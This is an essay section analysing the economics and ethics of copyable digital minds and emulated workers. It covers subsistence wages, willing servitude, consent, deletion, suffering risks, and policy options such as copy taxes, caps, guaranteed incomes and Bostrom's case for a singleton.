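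Total welfare can fall to zero even if every worker consents to its wage. Suppose every worker judges its own welfare correctly and refuses any wage below 2,000. Free entry then lowers the wage to 2,000, where every life is exactly neutral. This eliminates the whole gain of 37,000 points, just as free entry eliminates an investor's profit.

The result is very different if work is pleasant and virtual comforts cost almost nothing, so that a neutral life costs only 500 a year. When the wage reaches 1,000, each of the million workers is at +0.5, and the total is +500,000, higher than at any earlier point. This is roughly Hanson's picture, and on the total view he would be right to welcome every additional copy.

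The table assumes that welfare rises linearly with income, which is crude. If each doubling of income brings the same gain in welfare instead, the total peaks when the wage is 1.4 times the neutral income rather than 1.5 times, which changes little. The table also leaves out the owners of capital, who get richer throughout, but their gains would have to be very large to make up for a million lives at −1.

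### Workers designed to want the job

The argument so far has been about how good or bad the workers' lives are. Some philosophers think making willing workers could be wrong even if the workers were happy.

These philosophers worry that someone else might create a worker, or shape its desires, for his own purposes. Low pay is not their concern. Hanson insists in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* that earning a low wage is not like being a slave, and adds that most poor people in history were not employees.

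Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) defends building minds that want to do work people find unpleasant. A retriever enjoys fetching because breeders selected for it, and nobody wrongs the dog by throwing a stick. A robot might likewise long for the smell of clean laundry, which Petersen thinks is no stranger than the human desire to drink tea.

Petersen's critics reply that it would be repulsive to engineer humans who loved menial work, so it must also be wrong to engineer robots who do. Petersen finds it surprisingly difficult to explain what would be wrong with it. If the servant can choose its own aims, letting it do laundry respects them, and if it can't, we wrong it no more than we wrong a washing machine. The best remaining objection is that laundry is a poor substitute for friendship and philosophy. But nobody took a richer life away from this robot, because a robot that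 loved philosophy would have been a different individual. The objection is then that its makers should have created someone better off, which means that the robot's life has positive value but creating it wasted an opportunity.

Petersen's defence is weaker for emulations. It covers only minds that want to serve from the beginning, and he grants that it's wrong to change an existing person's desires against her will. Scanning a lawyer and editing the copy to love overtime seems closer to changing a person than to building one, since the copy starts with her memories and plans. He also suggests that followers of Aristotle could object to engineered humans but not to engineered robots, because only humans have a natural way of flourishing. That objection would presumably apply to emulated human minds too.

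Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating AI servants even if they enjoy serving, may leave whenever they like, never do anything immoral and have wanted to serve from the start. He argues that their makers still impair their autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves.

One of Bales's arguments concerns what the servants want. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Her deference seems to make her less autonomous, though she still has some wishes of her own, while Bales's servants have no desires unrelated to serving. His other argument concerns where the desires came from. In an example by Alfred Mele, Ann is a naturally hard-working student, and a dean hypnotises Beth, who is easy-going, to make her just like Ann. Beth then wants the same things as Ann, but her desires come from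 the dean.

Bales concludes that we have a moral reason not to create willing servants. This is a weaker claim than saying the servants would be better off not existing. His argument also fits Hanson's early emulations poorly. The contract lawyer, like Ann, became ambitious by living her own life, and an employer merely selects her. The firm that picks the most productive of 100 copies every Monday is a harder case, because after a year it has shaped the winner for its own purposes 52 times, and the winner looks more like Beth.

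A servant's enthusiasm can also be out of proportion to its task. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad 2025) discusses Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's example of a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its makers designed it to dive into the sun and send back data, and it looks forward to this with intense joy. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, the probe lacks self-respect and its makers were wrong to build it. A copy that happily ends its existence to improve the eighth decimal place of an output figure seems to be in the same position.

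### Consent by an earlier self

Bradley and Saad also imagine Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company deceives her about where she is, erases her memories, punishes unwanted thoughts and returns her to earlier states in which she worked better. One stage of refining her goals lasts 10 million subjective years, or just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad use Emma to list ten wrongs that a developer could easily commit, including wrongful creation, destruction and exploitation. They don't predict that a typical emulation would go through everything she does.

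Emma's consent can't justify this treatment, because the company starts the process that makes her agree before she has agreed to anything. The contract lawyer's case seems to avoid this problem, because she existed before the copying, understood the terms and agreed to them, and each copy remembers agreeing.

Her agreement may still not be enough. Bradley and Saad note that we demand stronger evidence of informed consent from someone who gives a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure, because the donor isn't the one who benefits. A copy that works to repay an investor is more like the donor. They add that earlier agreement doesn't prove a mind still agrees if it has changed a great deal since. A copy that has worked for ten years has had experiences that the woman who signed the contract never had. She could have quit a job she hated, but the copy's change of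 mind has no effect if the firm can restore the version that still agrees.

### Deletion, and whether a good life makes up for it

Bradley and Saad hold that destroying a person normally wrongs her seriously, with exceptions such as self-defence. Saving a backup helps only if somebody later runs it, and someone has to decide which of thousands of versions to keep and for how long.

The number of deaths could also affect the totals. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase obsolete minds very frequently and replace them with more productive ones. If death is bad in itself, and not just because it cuts off future life, more frequent deaths mean more harm for each year lived. Suppose a year of work is worth +1 and a firm fills the year with 365 copies that last one day each. If each death does more than 0.003 points of harm, the year as a whole is bad. Hanson compares ending such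 a copy to forgetting a party, and if he is right, the harm might be close to zero.

A firm might reply that its workers' lives are good overall, and that without the deletions and deceptions they would not have existed. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from Schwitzgebel. You may not punch a colleague in the nose, even if you helped her get a large pay rise that did her more good than the punch did harm. They add that compensation doesn't transfer between people. If you steal from one person, a generous gift to a stranger doesn't make up for the theft. The total view allows this kind of transfer when the happiness of 600 billion workers offsets some of the misery of 400 billion others.

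These objections don't imply that the workers would be better off not existing. Creating a worker on unjust terms can wrong it even if its life is well worth living.

### Risks of vast suffering

Sotala and Gloor define a "suffering risk" as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. An outcome can meet this definition even if only a small share of minds suffer. They cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them were in agony, the victims would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about 100,000 to one.

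They distinguish three kinds of outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, part of the population suffers hellishly, and there are enough victims to exceed all past suffering.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy even when we count everyone who will ever live.

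The mixed economy fits this scheme awkwardly. Its 400 billion miserable workers are several times as many as all the people who have ever lived, so it could be an astronomical suffering outcome if −5 counts as hellish. But it isn't a net suffering outcome, even though its total welfare is −0.8 trillion, because Sotala and Gloor count people without weighing how happy or unhappy they are, and 600 billion workers are happy.

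How long the economy lasts also affects the verdict. If it lasts 100 years as its workers experience them, the loss comes to 80 trillion. A later civilisation of 10 billion people at +200 would offset this loss in 40 years. A classical utilitarian, who adds up all happiness and suffering, might therefore accept the bad century for the sake of what followed. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would not, because on that view the later happy lives don't count in favour of anything.

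Sotala and Gloor list competitive upload economies among the outcomes that could cause vast suffering if nobody prevents them. They quote Bostrom's treadmill passage and present Hanson as the optimist. But they say his optimism depends on economic pressure and well-being coinciding by chance, and that he gives no reason to expect a good future if they don't. Given the evidence on cheerful workers, this criticism is a little unfair for unmodified emulations, but it fully applies to edited minds.

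Their own reasons for pessimism are also general. Many things have to go right for a life to go well, so random changes will usually make it worse. Bad events tend to affect people more than good ones, and people get used to marriage or a new job more completely than they recover from disability or widowhood. But the changes in a copied workforce would not be random, since employers would keep the ones that raised output. A firm could also restart workers from copies saved before anything bad happened to them.

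More hopefully, Shulman suggested in 2012 that even a weak preference for kindness could decide whether happiness outweighs suffering. Adding 10 billion minds designed for pleasure to the mixed economy would increase its population by 1 percent. If each were at +100, they would contribute 1 trillion and bring the total to +0.2 trillion. Sotala and Gloor reply that people could use the same technology to produce suffering just as efficiently, for example to extort concessions from those who care about preventing it. Adding the new minds would also leave the 400 billion workers at −5 no better off.

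## Whether copying could be limited

Another option would be not to create workers at −5. The wage argument assumes that anyone who can profit from another copy may make one, but a government or the workers themselves might prevent that. Hanson told io9 that he assumes light regulation because it is easier to analyse, and that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things.

### Agreements among copy families

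A copy family has more bargaining power than most human workers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families would decide centrally how many copies to make, to control the price of their labour. Such a family could refuse to run any member who undercut the rest.

Agreements between families are harder to keep. Suppose every family in a trade agrees to charge 1,500 a year for a worker that costs 1,000 to run. A family that charges 1,450 can take most of the work and still make 450 on each copy, or 450 million a year if it places a million of them. Even if every family keeps the agreement, an outsider can learn the trade and undercut them all. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that agreements would hold even within a family, because many copies would rather undercut a relative than stop existing, and contracts need someone to enforce them.

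A review of *The Age of Em* on Bayesian Investor Blog takes the book to mean that emulations could restrain wage competition, but less than they would like. The reviewer wanted to know whether wages would be 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. In a reply under the review, someone who is apparently Hanson guesses that 10 percent is typical. If subsistence means the running cost, a wage 50 percent above it lets a worker take eight hours a day off, only enough for a night's sleep. A wage 10 percent above it allows two hours and 11 minutes off, which is hard to reconcile with the book's 12-hour working day unless "subsistence" already includes sleep and rest.

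### Minimum wages, taxes and caps

In the earlier model, copying drives the wage from 100,000 down to a running cost of 1,000. To stop the fall at 3,000, a government would have to limit copying to about 37,000 workers for each original one.

| Rule | Workers | Wage | What each worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tax of 2,000 a year on each copy | 37,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
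| Cap, with investors owning the permits | 37,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cap, with each worker owning its permit | 37,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Minimum wage of 3,000 | 37,000 | 3,000 | 3,000, less any debt to its maker |

The tax reduces the number of workers but doesn't make the remaining ones richer. People stop making copies when the wage just covers the running cost and the tax, so each worker pays 2,000 to the government and lives on 1,000. If a neutral life costs 2,000 a year, 37,000 workers have a welfare of −1 instead of a million. On the total view this is a huge improvement, but it doesn't help the 37,000. Refunding the tax equally to all copies would cancel its effect, because investors would count on the refund when deciding whether to make another copy.

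Hanson noted that if we count each copy separately, a tax on copies to compensate people who lost their jobs would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. The workers would hand over the money, but they would take home 1,000 with or without the tax. The cost would fall on employers, who would now pay 3,000 for the same work.

Under a cap, the extra 2,000 goes to whoever owns the permit. If workers are to own their permits, the law would have to forbid them from signing the permits away in exchange for being created. Similarly, employers could get around a minimum wage by overcharging workers for training or hardware. A cap would also have to limit total running time instead of the number of minds, because one worker running 1,000 times faster can do the work of 1,000.

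Hidden copies would be a bigger problem. In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines that an emulation costs 10 dollars a year to create and the market wage is 100 dollars. Anyone who secretly runs an enslaved copy then gains 90 dollars a year. If inspectors find one in 100 hidden copies each year, the fine has to exceed 9,000 dollars per copy to make this unprofitable. Hanson quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who explains Russian serfdom similarly. When new land made labour scarce in the 16th century, free peasants could have demanded high wages, so landowners had more to gain by binding them to the land.

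Hanson concludes that letting wages fall to near subsistence, at which slavery brings little profit, would be safer. Whether a minimum wage would do more good than harm depends on how many hidden copies inspectors would miss, which nobody can estimate yet.

A country with strict rules would also have to compete with countries that had none. Hanson told io9 that if most governments were cautious, the emulation economy would grow in the few places that allowed it, and those places would soon dominate the world. On the Jim Rutt Show podcast, he contrasted our economy, which doubles every 15 years, with an emulation economy, which he expects to double every month. At those rates, a country that starts with a thousandth of world output would overtake the rest of the world combined in about ten months. If its economy doubled once a year instead, this would take nearly 11 years. Caplan's doubts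 about monthly doubling made little difference to the wage argument, but they matter here because governments might be able to negotiate a treaty in 11 years and almost certainly couldn't in ten months.

### A guaranteed income for every copy

A government could instead let wages fall and pay everyone a minimum income. Bostrom argued that if copying stayed unrestricted, such a programme would go bankrupt very quickly, however fast the economy grew.

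With monthly doubling, the number of claimants grows 4,096-fold in a year. If a million copies each receive 1,000 a year in an economy that produces 100 trillion, the guarantee at first costs 1 billion a year, a thousandth of a percent of output. A year later it costs about 4 trillion, and during the 17th month it exceeds the whole economy's output. If the economy were twice as large, this would happen only one month later.

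The guarantee also removes the usual limit on copying. If it pays 1,000 a year and a family can run a copy for 900, the family makes 100 a year on a copy that does no work. The number of claimants can then grow as fast as factories can build hardware. If claimants and output both doubled every month, the guarantee would at first cost the same share of output. But idle copies add nothing to output, and Bostrom thinks the number of copies could double within days.

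Fixing the total paid out and dividing it equally would prevent bankruptcy, but if the number of recipients doubled every month, a payment of 20,000 a year would shrink to about 5 after a year. Shulman and Bostrom point out that equal payments would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the lower amount a digital mind needs. Giving the money to whoever benefits most wouldn't help humans either, because digital minds are much cheaper to keep alive. In their later paper, they conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction even in the short run.

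### Making each family support its own copies

In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, one reader asks whether people could make as many copies as they liked if each family had to support its own members. Another answers that a simple market economy already works this way. The rule would stop families from passing the cost of their copies to everyone else, but it wouldn't keep wages up, because a family can support a copy that costs 1,000 and earns 1,001.

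A fuller proposal in the same discussion treats all copies of one person as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes, one guaranteed income and control over its own affairs. If there are 1,000 units and each receives 1 million a year, the total is 1 billion however many copies they make. A unit with ten members has 100,000 for each, while a unit with a million members has 1 for each. Because the copies share their unit's fixed income, making more copies can't bankrupt the guarantee.

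A guarantee per family also does little for the typical worker. If 999 families have ten members each and one family has a million, 99 percent of all individuals live in the large family and receive 1 a year each. A critic in the discussion similarly argues that most people will live in large families, with little for each member, unless such families are rare. The guarantee protects people who don't want to copy themselves, but most minds would still depend on their wages.

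Some copies will want to leave their families. A copy that has worked for 20 years may have little in common with its relatives, and they could threaten to delete it. If every copy that leaves gets a new guarantee of 1 million, families will split up to collect more money, and the programme will again become a guarantee per copy. If a copy can take only its share of the family's income, one that leaves the large family will have just 1 a year.

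The proposal's author suggests a yearly quota of departures, based on economic growth. Copies over the quota would stay with their families or wait in storage. At 5 percent growth, 50 new families could form in the first year. If one in 100 members of the large family wanted to leave, 10,000 copies would be waiting, and letting them all go would take about 49 years. A copy that kept running at 260 times human speed would experience nearly 13,000 years in that time.

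The author would also set up something like child protective services for copies that their families abuse. Another reader asks how this could work if families can kill members without penalty, since the threat of deletion could make a copy accept abuse. Any authority able to police the most powerful families would also need a monopoly on force, and the readers notice that this leads back to Bostrom's singleton.

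### Why expansion into space doesn't help for long

People could also expand into space to keep incomes up, but Bostrom pointed out that even at the speed of light, their resources would grow only as a power of the elapsed time. The total would grow with the cube of the time, like the volume of a sphere, so expanding for ten times as long would yield 1,000 times the resources. A population of copies that kept doubling would eventually outgrow these resources, since it would multiply about 1,000-fold every ten doublings.

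If resources grow as *t*³ and copies double every *D* years, resources per copy rise at first and then start to fall at

*t = 3D / ln 2 ≈ 4.3 D*

| Copies double every | Resources per copy start to fall after |
|---|---|
| Month | 4.3 months |
| Year | 4.3 years |
| 25 years | 108 years |
| 100 years | 433 years |

The formula assumes that resources are spread evenly through space, which overstates what is available in the early years because the nearest star is more than four light years away. If copies could double every month, they would multiply more than a quadrillion-fold before a ship arrived there. Over the long run, even a population that doubles only once a century, as in the last row, outgrows an expansion at the speed of light within a few centuries.

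### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Caps and minimum wages fail if somebody beyond their reach can still make copies. Bostrom makes a more general argument of this kind. He assumes that uncontrolled competition would favour "fitness-maximisers", agents that devote everything to growth, over the eudaemonic agents whose lives we value. He doesn't claim to know that this assumption is true. If it is, he argues as follows:

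1. Nobody can reliably keep fitness-maximisers from arising.
2. The only other way to protect eudaemonic agents is to change the conditions of success, so that they can thrive.
3. A local power that does this grows more slowly than its rivals and eventually loses to them.
4. So only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, can do it.

Engineers could almost eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change by learning, enhancing themselves or combining with modules from other minds. Preventing all of this might require what Bostrom calls a "fossilized world", which he thinks would be undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more.

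A small difference in copying rates can eventually turn a minority into the majority. In an example from *Superintelligence 18*, 99 percent of minds copy themselves once a year, while the other 1 percent also make an extra copy every ten years. If the copies behave like their originals, the minority grows by half relative to the majority every decade and outnumbers it after about 113 years.

Bostrom says it is hard to see a practical and ethical way to make people with such preferences disappear. Limiting emulations would not require this, because every copy comes from a scan. Scanning would probably be rare and expensive at first, so whoever controlled the scanners could turn away people who wanted a billion copies. This would gain some time, but every country would have to take part, and a mind that passed the screening might want something else after a few centuries. Bostrom suggests that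 minds could guard against such changes with "safety pacts" that let a trusted agent, such as a copy of the earlier self, undo changes the earlier self would have rejected.

Bostrom would change the conditions of success by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that keep theirs. A tax is better than a ban because firms could still outsource where it was most valuable. He also gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could pay for their own survival: others might rob them, their values might drift, and each might leave the others to pay. A million people could all want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, yet each may spend the money on something else because one contribution makes hardly any difference.

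### Whether a slow loser could keep its property

The claim that a local power would lose to its rivals can mean that it would become poorer or only that its share of total wealth would shrink. Suppose one group starts with 100 units of wealth, which grows by 2 percent a year, while a rival starts with the same amount and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year. After a century the slow group has 724 units and the fast one about 1.4 million. The slow group's share has fallen from half to 0.05 percent, but it has about seven times its original wealth.

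Bostrom recognises this possibility but objects that the fast growers would also take the resources in space that nobody owns yet. That would be a missed opportunity, a much weaker conclusion than that worthwhile lives would disappear.

He also doubts that the slow group could keep its property. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations continue at historical intervals but on digital timescales, an ordinary human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them. For example, a society that runs at 1,000 times human speed and seizes property once every 200 subjective years will have five seizures per calendar year. Conquest could also become more profitable, because an attacker who replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware and put it to work, whereas massacring a human population destroys the country's output.

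Much depends on whether attacking takes fewer resources than defending. A small country that can make itself not worth invading could keep its minimum wage indefinitely, however large its neighbours became. Bostrom's argument gives this possibility too little weight. But he does point out that a country which expects to lose may abandon its policies before anyone attacks.

He then considers what would happen if competition led to war. The war probably wouldn't divide eudaemonic agents from fitness-maximisers, since both kinds could join the same coalition. If technology let agents prove that their commitments were permanent, some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the coalition that eventually won. No member could later change sides, so the survivors would be safe forever.

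Bostrom calls this route a "detour" because the permanent alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, which people could have created without the war. Eudaemonic agents who chose the losing side might get nothing. Waiting also seems risky, because a coalition has little reason to offer good terms to agents that own almost nothing and produce less than others do. In the example, the slow group's share falls below 10 percent within 30 years, so it would need to make its deal early.

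Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that included its own means of enforcement. A treaty that successfully limited copying everywhere would therefore count, so it is almost true by definition that only a singleton could limit copying everywhere. Whether rival powers could make such a treaty work remains uncertain.

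Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs they call "treaty bots" could enforce agreements. Two powers that distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. The less skilled side could instead build it, and the more skilled side could inspect it. This avoids that problem, but only works if the less skilled side can build a capable enough AI.

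There may be solutions that nobody has thought of. The forum post *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to Hanson, lists six ways people might avoid living near subsistence and asks readers for more. It warns against calling an outcome inevitable just because we can't think of alternatives. That warning applies to Bostrom's conclusion as well as to Hanson's forecast.

### The dangers of a singleton

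Bostrom admits that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. Digital minds might make such a regime harder to remove. A government could staff its police with exact copies of an officer committed to its laws, and Bostrom and Shulman note that such a force would enforce tyranny as effectively as it would protect minority rights. A despot with this police force would need less support from anyone else, and under a global regime his opponents would have no foreign country to flee to.

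Limits on copying would also require intrusive enforcement, because any powerful enough computer could contain a mind. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector that looks at everything on a machine, reports whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memory of the rest. Its source code could be public so anyone could check it. This might protect privacy under a government that followed the rules, but a singleton that wanted to spy on people could replace the inspector.

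A singleton could also lead to stagnation. Bostrom replies that it could be fairly minimal and allow experiments, stepping in only when a development threatened its constitution. But if it set the cap on copying much too low, no other country would be free to show what more copies could achieve.

How much risk is worth taking depends on how the workers' lives would go without a singleton. If Hanson is right that their lives would be worth living, a singleton might prevent something good while exposing everyone to the danger of tyranny. If there would be a million workers with a welfare of −1 for each original worker, the risk might be worth taking, though a bad singleton could create just as many miserable workers.

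### Hanson's case for taxing and integrating emulations

Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, if voters insisted on doing something. A ban in one country would only delay the first uploads until another country created them. Even a world government might miss people who used encryption to hide their copies.

Hanson also thought a delay could make the change more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held up scanning, so the first uploads could run faster and make cheaper copies than they could have earlier. They would gain a lot of experience before anyone else could join them, and copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. The change would also be more sudden, which he thought could increase the risk of war.

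Hanson argued that a tax could leave almost everybody better off, because uploads would increase total wealth. He admitted that governments often fail to identify the losers they ought to compensate.

He advised integrating emulations into society as fully as possible to keep the peace. He wrote that short people could in theory kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted emulations to live and work with ordinary people, and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought treating them as property or taxing them very heavily would be especially unwise.

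These two pieces of advice conflict if the tax is meant to limit copying. In the earlier example, the tax that keeps wages from falling below 3,000 takes two thirds of each worker's pay. A 10 percent tax would be much easier to accept, but copying would continue until the wage fell to 1,111, leaving 729,000 workers instead of a million.

Integration would also be difficult at the speeds Hanson expects. He told io9 that a typical emulated office worker might run 1,000 times faster than a human. For that worker, a ten-minute conversation with a human friend would take about a week. Shared investments might still give humans and emulations a reason to keep the peace, but they would have few friendships like those that protect tall people from short people.

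### What Shulman and Bostrom recommend

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that lets people make a baby from garden waste every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how many children each person could have, because otherwise a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom infer that similar limits on digital minds may be acceptable. They hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A limit is easier to defend if we would also apply it to humans who could copy themselves.

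They suggest that anyone who wants to create a mind might first have to post a bond large enough to meet the mind's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. In the earlier example, a bond of 40,000 invested at 5 percent would pay a copy 2,000 a year, twice its running cost. As with permits, this would help the copy only if the law stopped its maker from claiming the money back as a debt. Makers might also have to share their vote with their copies, so that nobody could win an election by making more voters.

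Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which digital minds that are very efficient at producing well-being get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. If the economy grew a million-fold, the human share would still be 100 times everything we have now. The agreement would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny minority, so they suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it and will pass that wish on to the minds they design. People who share Bales's objection to willing servants might object to this too, since the makers would be choosing the new minds' values for their own benefit.

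In their later paper, which they list as forthcoming in a Cambridge journal in 2025, Bostrom and Shulman argue that the law must stop firms and states from creating minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, because these creators may lack the sympathy that parents usually feel. They also think an AI that can give informed consent shouldn't have to work without it. But they don't think consent alone is enough, since one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

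They also recommend designing digital minds and their surroundings so that the minds stay above the zero level nearly all the time and never fall far below it. Unlike a minimum wage, this rule concerns welfare itself, so a firm could satisfy it with contented workers who earned only their running cost. Inspectors would need a way to identify the zero level, and a firm that had edited its workers to say they were content would be hard to catch.

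Bostrom and Shulman prefer rules that many countries adopt together, because the most ethical developers may fall behind if only they accept heavy burdens. In the 2023 version of their paper, they thought it was too early to call for government regulation. In the meantime, they wanted more research and asked the largest AI organisations to make somebody responsible for representing the interests of digital minds.

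If copying can begin before the rules are ready, waiting makes it harder to limit. If a law took two years to pass, a population that doubled every month would grow nearly 17 million-fold in the meantime. Unless copies already had to share a vote, they could easily vote the law down.
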